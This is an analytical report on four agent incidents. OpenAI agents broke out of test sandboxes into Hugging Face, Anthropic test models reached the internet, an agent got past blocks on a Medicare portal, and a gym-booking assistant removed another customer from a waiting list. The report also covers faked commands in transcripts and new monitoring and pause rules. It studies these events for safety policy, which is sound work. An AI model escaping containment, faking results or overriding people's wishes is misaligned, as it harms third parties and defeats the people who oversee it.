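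OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after discovering it, by writing to a public mailbox. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor. The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and planned to move the data off the old portal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), a later article, uses emails and texts to show that there were delays within the government too.

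### The gym-booking agent

The smallest of the four incidents involved an ordinary user. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report about a user who asked an AI assistant to book classes at an Australian gym. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved either step, and the assistant couldn't put the other customer back on the list.

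The agency calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. In its notice, the agency doesn't name the product or explain how anyone found out. It advises people to approve and monitor what their agents do, especially when other people's services are involved, and advises businesses to check their software for weaknesses and authenticate users properly.

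### How reliable the accounts are

The main source for the first three incidents is the company whose model did the damage. Hugging Face provides some independent confirmation of the July attack. It detected the break-in itself, and the stolen credentials that OpenAI later recovered included two that Hugging Face had already replaced. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits OpenAI's explanation that the agents were pursuing a test result.

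Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, with six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the questions they agreed on did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of safeguards or the company's planned fixes. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had faked, although every fake they found was a small test.

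The evidence on the other two incidents is thinner. Nobody has published a technical account of how the agent got past the Medicare portal's blocks, and the gym case rests on a government summary of a news story.

Disclosed incidents are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. Anthropic found its three because it looked for them, and Jose and Thomas note that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases. A company that has reported nothing might have safer agents or might not have checked. Anthropic is the only one of these companies to report its incidents alongside a total number of runs. Six of its 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer could run 10,000 tests and still have a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The rate applies only to one company's cybersecurity tests, in which the models were assigned to carry out attacks.

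### Which rules might have prevented them

The entries in this table are judgements about what might have happened, made with knowledge of how each incident turned out.

| Incident | Fixed limit on autonomy | Permitted level for the agent | Capability threshold | Ordinary threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Only a broad ban on agents that write and run code, which would also have forbidden the test | Possibly, if the warnings in June and July had lowered it | Not at release; possibly if it had applied before testing | Partly: the shared package service was an obvious weak point, but cooperation between hundreds of agents was not |
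| Anthropic's tests | The same | Unlikely, because a test with fictional targets looks low-risk | Unlikely, because the break-ins used basic techniques | Yes, if it had led someone to check the internet connection |
| Medicare portal | Unclear, because the method isn't public | Plausibly, if something outside the model had restricted it to public pages | Unlikely at release; unclear before testing | Possibly, if it had covered harm to the websites the agent visited |
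| Gym booking | Unlikely, because booking a class doesn't require full autonomy | Yes, if the assistant had needed approval for each change | No | Yes, if the maker of the booking software had done one |

A threat model works best here, but the Hugging Face case shows why completing one may not be enough. OpenAI's report lists uncontrolled outbound network activity among the risks its controls were meant to address, so the company had already considered the general threat. But its safeguard depended on a shared service with flaws that were unknown at the time. OpenAI now warns that agents can combine weaknesses into an attack that nobody would notice by assessing each weakness separately. Threat modelling that goes through a diagram one element at a time is known to have the same problem.

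An expiry rule, under which an incident automatically cancels a test's approval, might have helped more than a longer list of threats. Somebody would then have had to reconsider the whole arrangement after the discovery on 5 July, including why agents had taken over the service. OpenAI instead fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed two days later. The reports establish that staff saw the warnings and that testing continued. Reviewers might still not have understood the warnings, since the people who knew about the message board in May might not have been among them.

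In Anthropic's case, the missing check was a simple test, before the runs began, of whether the machines could reach the internet. Each company could have assumed that the connection was the other's responsibility, which is the kind of coordination failure that STPA is designed to find. A risk score for the agent would probably have been less useful. Anthropic admits that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk, and a reviewer who believed the network was sealed would have had little reason to score it higher.

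The gym case poses a problem for the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a gym class surely is such a task, and the user risked very little, but the assistant harmed a stranger who had no say in how it was set up. Human approval might have worked well here, since a request to remove another customer from a waiting list is rare, clear and easy to refuse. But the more reliable fix is for the gym to stop one customer's account from changing another customer's place in its booking system, whether a person or an agent is using the account.

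### Why a threshold at release came too late

In three of the four cases, the agent caused the damage during testing, so a threshold at public release couldn't have prevented it. Such a threshold would never have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no plans to release that model.

Testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use, because the developer doesn't yet know what the model can do and deliberately removes safeguards to find out. Cybersecurity tests also reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test in preliminary experiments with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in released products, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran these experiments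 itself, but they suggest that the protections were concentrated at the wrong stage.

A threshold applied before testing can't depend on abilities that the test is meant to measure, but it can depend on containment. The developer can assume, until shown otherwise, that a new model is at least as capable as the last one. It can also measure the most relevant ability first. Anthropic now wants its testing partners to have each model look for weaknesses in its sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before the main test begins. This won't catch everything, because a model might find an escape route on its thousandth run that it missed in the trial.

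Sealing the sandbox also isn't always possible. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. The Medicare agent needed the web too. For tests like these, the condition has to be that something outside the model can detect and stop an action beyond the permitted scope. A developer that can't arrange that could give the agent saved copies of web pages, which would make the test less realistic but keep the agent away from other people's servers.

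Even a check before testing would have come late for OpenAI. During training, its agents left their first messages in the package service on 12 May and had used it to reach the internet by 26 May. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased over one of the training runs that produced the research model, because these attempts sometimes earned the model rewards.

An experiment by Anthropic supports the idea that flawed training contributes to this behaviour. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while the original model and several public ones misbehaved less. Another language model simulated all the tool calls, so the result shows a tendency but not what would happen on a real network. The result is still a good reason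 to check training tasks before a model practises on them with working tools.

None of the four incidents began in internal deployment, so they support a threshold there less directly. The main evidence is what happened to OpenAI's own systems in July, when agents that were supposed to be sealed off gained administrator access to research computers. An agent that helps staff with their work may start with some of that access, and wouldn't need to exploit an unknown flaw to misuse it. A developer therefore has reason to set conditions at three points before release: when a model first trains with tools, when anyone tests it with safeguards off, and when staff begin using it.

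### New rules for testing and training

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work while they changed their rules. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests.

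OpenAI's technical report describes these changes:

- High-risk code written by models must run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls.
- Automated monitors read models' reasoning and actions during the training and testing of frontier models. The company aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.
- Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.
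- Alignment tests cover models that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as those it plans to release.

The rule on pausing may matter most, because continuing a test now requires evidence that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, an alert reached the right people and they let the test continue. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it says this after studying the incident closely, and a different kind of attack might be harder to spot. Some of the other changes were still plans in August, including a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

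Anthropic concentrated on securing its tests, which it admitted earlier security work had missed. A classifier now blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the network settings before every test, confirm that each task is solvable, monitor runs as they happen and list what the model may and may not touch. It asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" can turn out to be false.

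Training tasks also get more scrutiny, though much of this began before the incidents. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as loopholes and broken instructions. It acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed tasks stayed in use.

There is little outside evidence yet that any of these rules work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether a developer's fixes address the causes of an incident, a question that was outside the scope of its review at OpenAI. At the end of August, Anthropic was planning a METR review of its own incidents. A developer could also test its response directly by staging a harmless escape during a real test, without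 warning the staff on duty, and timing how long they take to stop the run.
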